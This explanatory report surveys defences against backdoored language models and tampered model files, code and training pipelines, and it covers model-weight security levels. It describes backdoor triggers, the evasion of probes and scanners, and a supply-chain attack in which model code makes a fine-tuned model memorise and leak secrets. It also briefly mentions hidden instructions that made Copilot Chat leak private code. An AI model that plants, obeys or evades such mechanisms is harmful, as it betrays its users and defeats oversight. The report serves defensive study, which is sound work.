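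The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models whose trigger always produced the same output, and flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In a harder test with six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most. An auditor using it needs the model's weights but doesn't need to know what the backdoor does. ICLScan, one of the methods it outperformed, requires full knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour, according to AI News.

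The result on clean models is encouraging, but only 13 were tested. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. Even a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag more than 25,000 of the 2.56 million models on Hugging Face.

The method also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned training data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, who developed a rival method, tried the scanner's approach on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation. The scanner's approach is also weak against triggers that depend on context, because there may be no fixed string to recover. The file paths in Hu and colleagues' experiment might be difficult for this reason, since any path containing the company's name would activate the backdoor.

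In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test set of about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Their auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three methods searched for the trigger using the model's gradients, which show what small change to the input would most encourage the bad behaviour. They never found the real trigger. Instead they found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor.

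The researchers did better with a simpler method. They inserted about 24,000 candidate tokens, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. But the researchers had added that trigger to the list themselves, and they put each candidate in the position used during poisoning. The test therefore shows that an auditor can recognise a trigger that is already on the list, but not that an auditor can find a long phrase that nobody thought to include.

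No method in the study found every backdoor, but Hughes and colleagues noticed that some poisoned models became unusually easy to jailbreak in general or scored oddly on a test of truthfulness. Such signs could prompt a closer look, although careless fine-tuning might also cause them.

An auditor may not need the exact trigger to find a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative words anywhere in the prompt also set off the backdoors it studied. This isn't true of every backdoor, since Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned models mostly ignored phrases that merely resembled the trigger.

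#### Comparison with a clean model

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use a public model that they assume to be clean as a reference. They fine-tune it on about 10,000 harmless prompts until its internal activity closely matches the suspect model's. Because those prompts don't contain the trigger, the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour without learning the backdoor. The auditor then gives both models a wider range of prompts and scores each prompt x by how far they differ:

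s(x) = Σ ‖h_reference(x) − h_suspect(x)‖,

where h is the list of numbers that represents the model's internal activity at one layer, and the sum runs over all layers. High scores suggest subjects that deserve a closer look.

The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts in this way and scored each ranking, with 1 meaning that the groups most closely related to the backdoor came first. The best result on a backdoored model was 0.91, compared with 0.31 for a random order. The worst, on a model with a literal trigger string, was about 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. Even for that model, the ten highest-ranked groups were far more informative than ten chosen at random.

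These scores measure how well the method directs an auditor's attention, and are not detection rates. An auditor still has to read the top prompts and work out what they have in common. The test pool also included a few groups of prompts that the researchers chose because the prompts were close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain similar prompts. That argument is more convincing for a backdoor about a popular subject than for one tied to an obscure phrase.

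Unlike trigger reconstruction, the method does not require the model to have memorised any poisoned data, and it can also detect other hidden behaviour, such as censorship of particular topics. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained a backdoored model to evade the comparison, they could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. The method mainly needs a trustworthy reference model, because the difference might never appear if the reference carried the same backdoor.

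#### Reading a model's internal activity

Some methods look for signs of the trigger inside the suspect model alone. One is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes experiments in which probes had a more than 99% chance of ranking a random prompt that would set off a backdoor above a random ordinary one. Some of the probes were trained on general pairs of contrasting examples that did not contain the trigger, so a defender could build one without knowing the trigger.

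In those experiments, researchers had planted the backdoors under controlled conditions. According to the same source, another family of models, or a backdoor trained to evade a known probe, might not show the same signal. A probe of this kind is most useful while a model is running, when it can raise an alarm as the trigger arrives, but it cannot identify the trigger for an auditor in advance.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, whose triggers switched English text to French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But a feature that detected the trigger did not always control the response, so switching it off might leave the backdoor working. Switching off certain other features did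 suppress the backdoor. The researchers knew the triggers and compared prompts with and without them, which an outside auditor could not do.

Working backwards from a suspected behaviour to an unknown trigger is harder. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tested methods for doing this with triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. The methods worked on simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

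### Removing a backdoor or containing it

An owner who finds a trigger can train the model to respond normally to it, much as Souly and colleagues did with German questions. The evidence is mixed on whether training can remove a backdoor when the trigger is unknown. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved removal in the models tested. This technique pushes a model's internal activity towards bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. Haselhorst and colleagues cite 2024 experiments in which backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In those experiments, adversarial training could also leave the trigger better hidden. After such training, a model that no longer misbehaves in tests may have lost its backdoor, or may still have one that activates in fewer cases.

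Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's actions before it takes them. Whatever the trigger is, the agent has to issue a command to cause harm, and other software can block that command or ask the user to approve it. Running the agent in an isolated environment with few permissions limits the damage if a command gets through. These measures make agents slower and less convenient, and users who approve dozens of commands a day may stop reading them.

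Checks on a model's actions don't catch a planted preference, because a biased recommendation looks like any other answer. Such a preference is easier to test for in one respect, because it needs no trigger. An auditor can ask about two companies, then swap their names and ask again, as Graf and colleagues did, but must first think to test that pair.

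## How can training code and model files be tampered with, and how is their origin checked?

Loading some models means running code that a stranger wrote, so an attacker who can alter a model file or its accompanying code does not need to poison the training data.

### Model files that run programs

Most AI software is written in the programming language Python, whose usual format for saving objects is Pickle. A Pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object in memory. These instructions can call almost any function on the computer, so a malicious model file can copy passwords or delete documents while appearing to load normally.

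Newer formats such as Safetensors and GGUF store data in a fixed layout and contain no instructions to run, but Pickle remains common. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found Pickle files in 9.3% of them, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

Monthly downloads of repositories with Pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). The figures probably overstate the danger, because developers who switch to Safetensors often leave the old Pickle copy in place. *PickleBall* (2025) reports 1.7 billion monthly downloads for repositories that hold both formats, and many people who downloaded from them may have loaded the safe Safetensors copy.

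A restricted loader blocks any function that is not on an approved list. This stops previously unseen attacks, but also harmless models that need unusual functions. One such loader rejected 51 of 252 harmless models. A scanner reads the file before it is loaded and warns the user. PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models in Qin and colleagues' tests. About a third of the Pickle files with a Hugging Face scan result carry a "caution" label, so users will probably start to ignore the warnings.

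Scanners can also miss malicious files that have been packed in unusual ways. Three leading scanners could not read such files, although the AI software would still have opened them. Qin and colleagues' scanner checks how a file uses each function as well as the function's name. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test set and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. They built the test set themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how well the scanner would work against attackers who study it first.

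### Code that comes with the weights

A safe file format does not help if the model also needs its own code. When researchers invent a new model design, the standard software cannrun it, so they publish Python files alongside the weights. The user has to turn on a setting that lets these files run, and the files then have the same access to the computer as any other program the user starts.

Some model repositories contain code that runs on the user's machine when the model is loaded. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, found such code in 1.74% of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, and in about 45,000 repositories across five platforms. None of the platforms fully isolates the code from the rest of the user's machine. The study also examined online discussions, in which some developers thought that the setting that allows this code to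 run only allowed a model's description to load.

The researchers' scans found a lot of careless programming but no clear evidence of hidden malware. They also tried the scanners that Hugging Face uses for model files, which found nothing in the code that runs when a model is loaded. Those scanners mainly inspect saved weights, so this result is only weak evidence that the code is safe.

### Stealing secrets through model code

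*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, Nanjing University, April 2026) describes how a malicious author could use this access to attack a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on private data. The company trains the model on machines with no internet connection, then offers it as an online service. The attacker wrote the code that came with the model but never sees the company's data, weights or training scripts, and can only send the service questions, as any customer can.

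During fine-tuning, the altered code searches for strings that look like access keys, phone numbers or identity numbers, and makes the model memorise each one under a label. The attacker later asks the model for the string under each label. Each answer includes a check code, which lets the attacker tell a real secret from one the model made up.

The researchers planted invented secrets that made up about 0.37% of the training tokens, matching the share of private details they had found in a collection of company emails. They counted a secret as recovered only if the model returned both the secret and its check code exactly. Llama 3.2 3B reproduced 98.4% of the secrets in programming data, 99.1% in emails and 100% in medical questions. Its scores on the ordinary tasks were at most 3% lower than after clean fine-tuning. An earlier attack that tampered only with weights recovered none of the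 secrets.

The attack became less reliable when there was more to memorise. When secrets made up 0.68% of tokens, the success rate fell to 67% for the 3B model and 85% for an 8B model.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Four programs that scan code for security problems | No alerts |
| 30 code reviews by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol | No review recognised the attack |
| A filter for unsafe answers | Blocked 77% of plain secrets, but only 6% of disguised ones |
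| A filter for odd words in requests | 99.9% of secrets still leaked |
| A search for the trigger using the model's gradients | Found no working trigger |
| Differential privacy | Stopped the attack, but cost more than half of what fine-tuning had gained |

Differential privacy is a weaker defense than the result suggests, because the attacker's code runs inside the training program and could turn it off. The training loss looked normal throughout, and training took 13.8% longer, which a company would hardly notice without a clean run to compare.

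Cutting the machines off from the internet did not help, because the secrets leaked through the model's answers. Li and colleagues did not test stricter isolation of the code or monitoring inside the training process. Their main advice is not to trust model code by default and to remove passwords and keys from training data. Distrusting model code may be hard in practice, since nearly half of the 60 top text-generation models on Hugging Face need their own code. Removing passwords and keys would have limited the loss here whatever the code did.

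### The ByteDance intern

Someone who works at an AI company can tamper with its training directly, without tricking the company into downloading anything. In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. Posts on Chinese social media had claimed that he disrupted work on more than 8,000 processors and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial models were unaffected. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

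Some unconfirmed posts said that he had hidden harmful code in model files that colleagues then loaded. If so, Pickle-style files are a security risk inside companies as well as on public websites. But the public account comes mostly from his former employer and anonymous posts, so it is poor evidence of how he did it or how much damage he caused.

Sabotage of this kind can be hard to recognise because training runs also fail or give erratic results for innocent reasons. Checks on a file's origin would not stop an employee who has permission to change it. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) recommend dividing duties between people, requiring approval for changes and keeping audit logs.

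### Checking where a file came from

Someone who downloads a model can check its origin in five steps.

1. **Hash the file.** The user compares the file's hash with the one that the developer published. An intruder who can replace a file on a website can often replace the published hash too.
2. **Check the signature.** The developer signs a list of the files' hashes with a secret key, and anybody can verify the signature with the matching public key. Sigstore, a widely used signing system, ties signatures to a login identity and records them in a public log, as *Sentry* (2025) explains. A developer who watches the log can spot signatures that somebody else made in its name.
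3. **Check how the file was made.** A build attestation is a signed record of the source code, the build service and the instructions that produced a file.
4. **Read the list of components.** A bill of materials, such as the House chairmen want for AI products, shows which products need attention when somebody finds a flaw in one component.
5. **Refuse anything that fails.** The software that loads the model should do this automatically, before it opens the file.

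Developers have made more progress with signing models than with checking the signatures at download. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that users still have to set up the check themselves. Red Hat ships a tool that automates the check for one kind of cloud system.

Developers also commonly sign a model's weights but not the templates and settings files around them, according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026). A template adds text to each request before the model receives it, so someone who edits the template can change the product's behaviour without altering a signed file. Signing all of these files, and checking the signatures whenever the model runs, would prevent the attack that the paper describes.

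#### Converted copies

Many people run a quantized copy of a model made by someone other than the developer, and the developer's signature doesn't cover that copy. The person who made it can sign it, but a dishonest person could add a backdoor before signing.

An outsider could check a converted model file by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of GGUF models and found that none recorded everything needed to do this. GGUF has no field for the software and hardware settings of the conversion, so publishers would have to record them elsewhere.

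The conversions can often be repeated once the missing details are known. Liu and Tsai studied four repositories that disclosed all their inputs except two settings, worked out those settings, and reproduced seven of eight files exactly. Much ordinary software can already be reproduced this way. For example, more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, come out identical when rebuilt.

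An approximate match can't rule out tampering. In Liu and Tsai's tests, harmless differences between computers could hide changes in up to about 0.2% of a model's weights, and their statistical test missed a carefully targeted change.

### Valid attestations on malicious packages

The TanStack packages that spread the Mini Shai-Hulud worm in May 2026 had genuine build attestations. The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

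SLSA (2026), the project behind the main standard for build attestations, explains how this happened. The attacker submitted a proposed change to TanStack's code, as any outsider can, and an automatic job ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges. That code left tampered files in a cache, a store of reusable files that different jobs share. When the release job later fetched those files, the attacker's code ran inside it, took the temporary credential that identified the job as TanStack's, and published the packages.

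The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, its release instructions and the build service, so a customer who checked all three would have accepted the packages. The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* points out that temporary credentials were meant to replace permanent ones that thieves could steal. The system worked only if the machine running the job was trustworthy.

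Several reports said that the TanStack packages had met Build Level 3 of the SLSA standard. The SLSA project says they had met only Level 2, which requires a hosted build service that signs its records. Level 3 also requires that one build cannot tamper with another's cache or reach the signing credentials. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but those requirements match what went wrong. Level 3 would not have helped if the malicious code had been in the source that TanStack's maintainers approved.

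The attack could have been detected sooner. Both release jobs failed, yet new packages appeared while they ran, and an alert for that combination would have caught the attack within minutes. Independent groups could also have rebuilt the packages from the public source on their own machines, where the tampered cache would have had no effect, and noticed that their packages differed from the published ones.

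A training run is a kind of software build that takes a long time and depends on many outside packages. If the training job can access the key that signs the finished model, a single tampered package could corrupt the model and give it a valid signature. Keeping the key on a separate system would prevent the package from signing anything, but the package could still corrupt the weights before the developer signs them.

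### Proving what a model was trained on

If the training data contained 250 planted documents, the developer would sign a backdoored model without knowing it. Every customer's signature check would still succeed, because nobody had changed the file since the developer signed it.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed that developers should prove which data produced a model, and called any method of doing so a Proof-of-Training-Data. In one of the paper's tests, an auditor uses checkpoints from the training run to check whether the developer trained on the data it declared. The test works because a model briefly does unusually well on text it has just trained on.

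It is much harder to show that the developer used no other data. A few extra documents barely affect such statistics, but can be enough to create a backdoor. *PoTS* (2025) checks individual training steps and detects poisoned examples once they make up about 10% of a step. But one poisoned document from Souly and colleagues' experiment would make up only about 0.02% of an Olmo 3 batch.

#### Repeating the training

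An auditor could instead repeat the training and compare the weights, but the two sets normally differ even if everybody is honest. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add numbers in different orders. These small differences grow over a long training run.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Gensyn trained Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, while forcing every sum into a fixed order. This lets anyone repeat a single training step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the published result. Training ran about five times slower than with standard software. The team could train on only a tenth as much text as a comparable Olmo model had, and Open-1B scores worse on tests.

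Nobody can repeat the whole run on one machine, so auditors have to share the work or check a sample. If k of N steps are false and an auditor repeats s steps chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s steps from n. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, work this out for a fine-tuning run of 200 steps. Checking ten of them gives a 41% chance of catching a provider who falsified ten, but only a 5% chance if the provider falsified one.

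If only one step is false, the formula gives a chance of s/N of finding it. Open-1B's run had roughly 85,000 steps, so a 90% chance of finding one false step would mean repeating about 76,000. Sampling therefore works well against a provider who cheats often to save money, but poorly against someone who inserts poisoned data once. The 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues would fit into one of Open-1B's steps, although the researchers found that poison works less well when it is concentrated.

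Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds of catching cheating by checking steps with unusual statistics more often. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered training settings. The method made the audit 38% slower when the cheating consisted of skipped steps, which left few traces in the statistics.

#### Cheaper certificates

In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the training program records a compact fingerprint of the weights and data at every step, and only a few steps are repeated in full. This slowed training by at most 19% on a model with 2 billion weights. The resulting certificate can show whether a particular text was in the training data. In the fast version, a small program on the developer's own machines makes the record. The guarantee then holds only if the developer cannot tamper with that program, which is presumably the first thing a dishonest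 developer would try.

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid that assumption. It is a mathematical proof that lets an auditor check that a computation was correct without seeing the data behind it. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image model. Even at that speed, proving half a million steps would take about 14 years, and Olmo 3 32B needed more steps than that.

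Liang and colleagues therefore prove a model's test results, which is easier. The developer commits to a set of weights, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the proof shows that the results came from those exact weights. Proving the main calculations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. The developer cannot swap in a better model for the test, but the proof doesn't cover the training data, and a backdoored model would pass unless a question happened to contain the trigger.

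#### Poison in the declared data

All these methods compare what a developer did with what it declared. If the declared dataset contains a planted comment, an honest developer will train on it and every proof will succeed. Xia and colleagues state that their audit cannot detect this case.

A proof of what a model was trained on is still useful once someone finds poisoned data by other means. If researchers discovered a planted page in Common Crawl, a developer with a certificate like Liu and Sharma's could prove to customers whether its model had trained on that page.

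## What would it take to keep training data and code secret?

A digital signature shows whether someone has changed a file, but not whether they have copied it. Keeping training data and code secret therefore requires separate protection, and how much depends on who might try to steal them. Good passwords may stop a hobbyist, but an intelligence service can wait years for one of its agents to get hired.

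### Five classes of attacker

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited skills, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Hackers looking for easy targets |
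| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, a company's own staff |
| 4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| 5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

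Employees belong to class 3. They have much less money than a criminal group, but they already have access, and stopping them takes a similar investment.

Each security level is the protection needed against the attacker class with the same number, so level 3 should stop criminal groups and dishonest employees. RAND describes levels 1 to 4 as likely to work against their attackers, but says only that level 5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations.

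The RAND team listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights. It consulted 32 experts, 14 of them staff at leading AI companies, and scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker on a scale from 1 to 5. The team generally assigned a defence to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it counters. Eight attacks were infeasible for classes 1 to 3 but feasible for class 4 or 5, so a company concerned only about criminals can ignore them.

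In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the method to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model and the code that implements it. They kept 38 attack vectors from the earlier work and added six. Five of the new ones involve people or surveillance: former employees, conversations designed to draw out secrets, spying from outside a building, spying from inside it, and looking over someone's shoulder. The sixth is poisoned training data that makes a model collect or leak secrets when triggered.

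The security levels for insights build on those for weights. A company first protects its models at a suitable level and then takes further measures to protect its methods, though it may aim for a higher level for one than for the other. Neither set of levels was designed for raw training data. Many of the same measures would protect this data, but the experts did not rate the ways of stealing it.

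### The routes that experts rated most feasible

The experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consistently put human intelligence (attacks that work through people) first. These attacks include bribery, blackmail and planted job candidates, but the experts also worried about employees who give secrets away without realising it. For example, a stranger at a conference dinner can steer a friendly technical conversation towards a company's unpublished work. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly and may not know which details their employer considers secret.

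Even class 1 attackers have some routes in, including exposed passwords and keys, badly configured systems, former employees, staff who can be tricked, and corrupted software packages. These attacks succeed mostly because the defender made a mistake, such as leaving an outdated component in OpenAI's user forum. Tampering with hardware before delivery is much harder because it takes physical access or contacts at a manufacturer.

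Looking at a screen takes no technical skill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which testers tried to read sensitive information off screens and desks at 46 companies. The testers succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. A glimpse of a screen is at most a first step toward stealing weights, but a few lines of code or a whiteboard diagram may be the whole secret.

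A company's own AI tools can also leak. If a coding assistant can search every repository, it may suggest restricted code to an employee who has no permission to open the original file. In 2025, researchers showed that hidden instructions could make GitHub's Copilot Chat reveal source code and keys from private repositories.

The ratings come from only twenty people, ten who attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten who filled in worksheets. Only one was listed as an expert in AI research, although researchers know best where a method is written down and who understands it. Three specialised in human intelligence, which may be partly why that threat ranked highest. The experts gave yes-or-no answers, which RAND combined and converted to a five-point scale. The report refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but they are not there, so outsiders cannot see how much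 the experts disagreed.

The ratings are also more than a year old. The panel met 13 months before Hacktron's researchers used Claude to break into OpenAI's code, and such tools may have made some attacks possible for weaker attackers. The panel's general warning about people and careless mistakes is more reliable than any exact ranking, because the known thefts support it.

### Why code is harder to hold than weights

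Weights are easier to guard because they are large. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers or read them out over the phone. A company can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. RAND's level 4 for weights includes a limit enforced by hardware, which an intruder who controls only the software cannot raise.

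If the limit is r bytes a second, a file of S bytes needs at least

t = S / r

seconds to get out. Suppose the limit is 100 kilobytes a second. Two terabytes of weights, enough for a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, would take 20 million seconds, or about 231 days. Two megabytes of training code would take 20 seconds.

| What the thief wants | Size | Time at 100 kilobytes a second |
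|---|---|---|
| Training code | 2 megabytes | 20 seconds |
| 10,000 expert-written problems of 5 kilobytes each | 50 megabytes | 8 minutes |
| An archive as large as the one TeamPCP said it took from Mistral | 5 gigabytes | 14 hours |
| A model with 32 billion weights | 64 gigabytes | 7 days |
| A model with a trillion weights | 2 terabytes | 231 days |
| A full collection of training text | 10 terabytes | 1,157 days |

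The last row uses a 2023 rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded 10 terabytes. A thief could compress the text to perhaps a third of its size, but sending it out would still take more than a year. The limit therefore protects bulk text very well, but the more valuable filters, mixing recipes and expert-written examples are small enough to send out within minutes or hours.

A limit tight enough to protect code would make the machines useless for almost any work. To hold back two megabytes of code for 231 days, a company would have to let out no more than one byte every ten seconds. Code is also in many more places than weights are. RAND's level 2 already confines weights to servers, but engineers read and edit code all day on their own computers and discuss it in messages and meetings.

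Even for weights, a limit of 100 kilobytes a second restricts what a model can be used for. At about four bytes per token, that is 25,000 tokens a second, which could serve 500 people at once if each received 50 tokens a second. That might be enough for a company's own researchers, but not for a popular chatbot.

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) accept this restriction for the most sensitive models. The standard is a first draft, published in March 2026 by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. It places the weights in "weight enclaves", small isolated networks with a physical cap on outgoing data. The cap should hold even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the intruder. To save capacity, a company can remove a model's written reasoning inside the enclave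 and send out only the answer.

Researchers run their experiments on a larger network outside the enclaves, so the cap does not protect most research code. Thiergart and colleagues rely on isolation, locked buildings and staff checks to protect that network.

### The five levels at one company

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate their levels with an imaginary AI company. One of its teams has found a training recipe that saves a lot of compute. Dr Chen, who is choosing training data for another team, needs to know how the savings depend on the data. With no protection, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr Chen downloads it to her laptop.

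Level 1 is ordinary security: multi-factor login, encrypted disks, and software that monitors for intruders. The company keeps its experimental models off the public internet and turns off macros, the small programs inside office documents that often carry malware. Dr Chen can now read the recipe in a secure internal repository, but so can every other employee. An attacker who tricks any of them into giving up a login can read it too.

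At Level 2, staff also share research only with people who need it. Dr Chen asks her manager, and the other team's leader sends a summary instead of the recipe. The company also controls phones and laptops centrally, approves browser extensions, and bans sensitive discussions on personal messaging apps. When people leave, it cancels their access and reminds them of what they have agreed to keep secret. These measures cost little, but the sharing rule depends on managers' judgement.

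At level 3, staff begin to notice the restrictions. The company divides its secrets into compartments, each with a code name and a list of the people allowed in, which its systems enforce. When somebody from the recipe team sends Dr Chen a summary with the techniques removed, software logs the transfer and raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything before. The company bans personal devices and USB drives for research, screens new staff, and looks for unusual behaviour, such as an engineer suddenly opening hundreds of files. It also reviews outside software packages and locks their versions, so that a corrupted update cannot be installed automatically.

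At Level 4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who takes over every server in Dr Chen's compartment still can't read the recipe. Two people must approve her summary, which carries a hidden mark that identifies her copy if it leaks. Her computer tracks any document she bases on it and blocks unauthorised copying. Machines that run the most sensitive work have no internet connection, and developers cannot use coding assistants hosted by outside companies. The company may plant slightly different false details in different copies so that it can trace a leak to its source.

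These measures also affect people's private lives. Staff at level 4 need approval for foreign travel, report relationships that someone could exploit, and have their bags searched on the way out. Those in the most powerful roles must take holidays, because a colleague who covers for them may notice something wrong.

At level 5, the two teams work in separate shielded buildings, and Dr Chen does not know who is on the other team. Her request goes through an office whose staff are not allowed to see technical content. Two people then carry the approved summary to her building on a storage device. Nobody works from home or belongs to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and some staff may have to live on site. The company buys equipment for different compartments from different suppliers.

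### What each protection stops

Compartments limit how much a thief gets from one break-in. A spy who wants everything has to recruit someone in each compartment, which gets harder as the number of compartments grows. Compartments do not stop people from stealing what they work on. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, had permission to see the documents he copied, and a compartment for data-centre software would have had to include him.

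With two-person approval, one dishonest employee or one stolen login is not enough to copy a protected file. Two employees could still conspire, though this is harder if the company keeps changing who works with whom. Approval also doesn't protect a method that someone has legitimately read and remembers.

An air-gapped network, which has no outside connection, keeps out remote intruders and prevents a corrupted package from sending anything back to its author. But people still have to bring in data and software. RAND cites a count of 17 families of malicious software, found over 15 years, that crossed air gaps on USB devices. Secrets can also leave inside the finished product, as they did in Li, Zhou and colleagues' attack through model code.

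Confidential computing keeps data encrypted until it reaches a protected part of the processor, so a developer can rent computers from a cloud company without the company being able to read the data. Current AI chips do not fully meet the needs of level 5. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and manufacturers do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. An intruder might also combine several approved operations to extract data that none of them would reveal alone. Confidential computing protects weights and datasets better than code, because engineers need to see the code they are working on.

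Vetting tries to keep spies and vulnerable people away from secrets. Thiergart and colleagues propose dividing staff into five tiers. Everyone would fill in a long disclosure form based on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and the company would also interview people in the top two tiers and their referees. It would repeat the checks every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest. From the third tier up, staff would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Ding hid his ties to two Chinese companies from Google, and he could have left them off a form too, so companies still need to monitor people who pass the checks.

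### Measures that take years to prepare

A company can introduce multi-factor login in weeks, but a shielded building takes years. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force wants American developers to be able to switch to Security Level 5 within three to six months of deciding to. The draft standard concentrates on work that has to start now to make that possible by 2028 or 2029.

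For buildings, the standard adapts the American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. Visitors enter through a small chamber with two doors, which stops anybody from slipping in behind an employee. Computers give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are doing, so the racks holding the weights need shielding that cuts those signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Adding all this to a finished data centre would be difficult, so Thiergart and colleagues want it in the plans from the start.

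Chips take just as long, because a developer that wants an AI processor that can hide its memory from the rest of the computer has to persuade the manufacturer before the design is final. A small developer may have little influence over a company like Nvidia, which is one reason for several developers to agree on a common list of requirements. Staff checks also take time, because the developer has to hire investigators, settle what employment and privacy law allows, and work through a queue of people.

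The hardest problem is isolating a network that needs enormous amounts of outside data. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all incoming material in a separate area until software has searched it for poison and other attacks. People would review whatever the software flags. They acknowledge that no existing method reliably detects poison from a skilled attacker. A company could therefore implement the whole standard and still train on a few hundred planted documents.

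The draft also leaves open whether a developer could train one model across several sites. It forbids direct network links between enclaves, so developers would have to use encrypted storage devices for any large transfer. Those that spread a training run over several data centres would have to change how they train or put everything in one place.

### Promises and practice

In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI published policies that call for stronger safeguards as models become more capable. RAND found in 2024 that such policies often named the attackers a company wanted to stop but did not yet set out concrete security measures. Security staff from both companies and a former security chief of Google DeepMind have since contributed to the SL5 Standard. Their help suggests that they take the threat of theft by states seriously, but it does not commit their employers to meeting the standard. Thiergart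 and colleagues also note that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that many developers probably meet levels 1 and 2 already, and that most of level 3 resembles what defence contractors do. This is an informed guess about the industry, not the result of inspections.

An inspection has to go further than a company's written policies. Google's file logs and OpenAI's block on newly published packages would have counted on paper as protections in place or on the way, but neither stopped the thefts described earlier. An auditor would also need to ask whether such measures covered every machine and whether anybody read the logs.

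Auditors have had no agreed standard to test against. IAPS found that none existed specifically for AI data centres, and RAND warns companies not to use its security levels as a compliance checklist. General security standards leave gaps, such as too little guidance on who may access checkpoints, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*. Monitoring designed for office networks may also fail to keep up with a training cluster's traffic.

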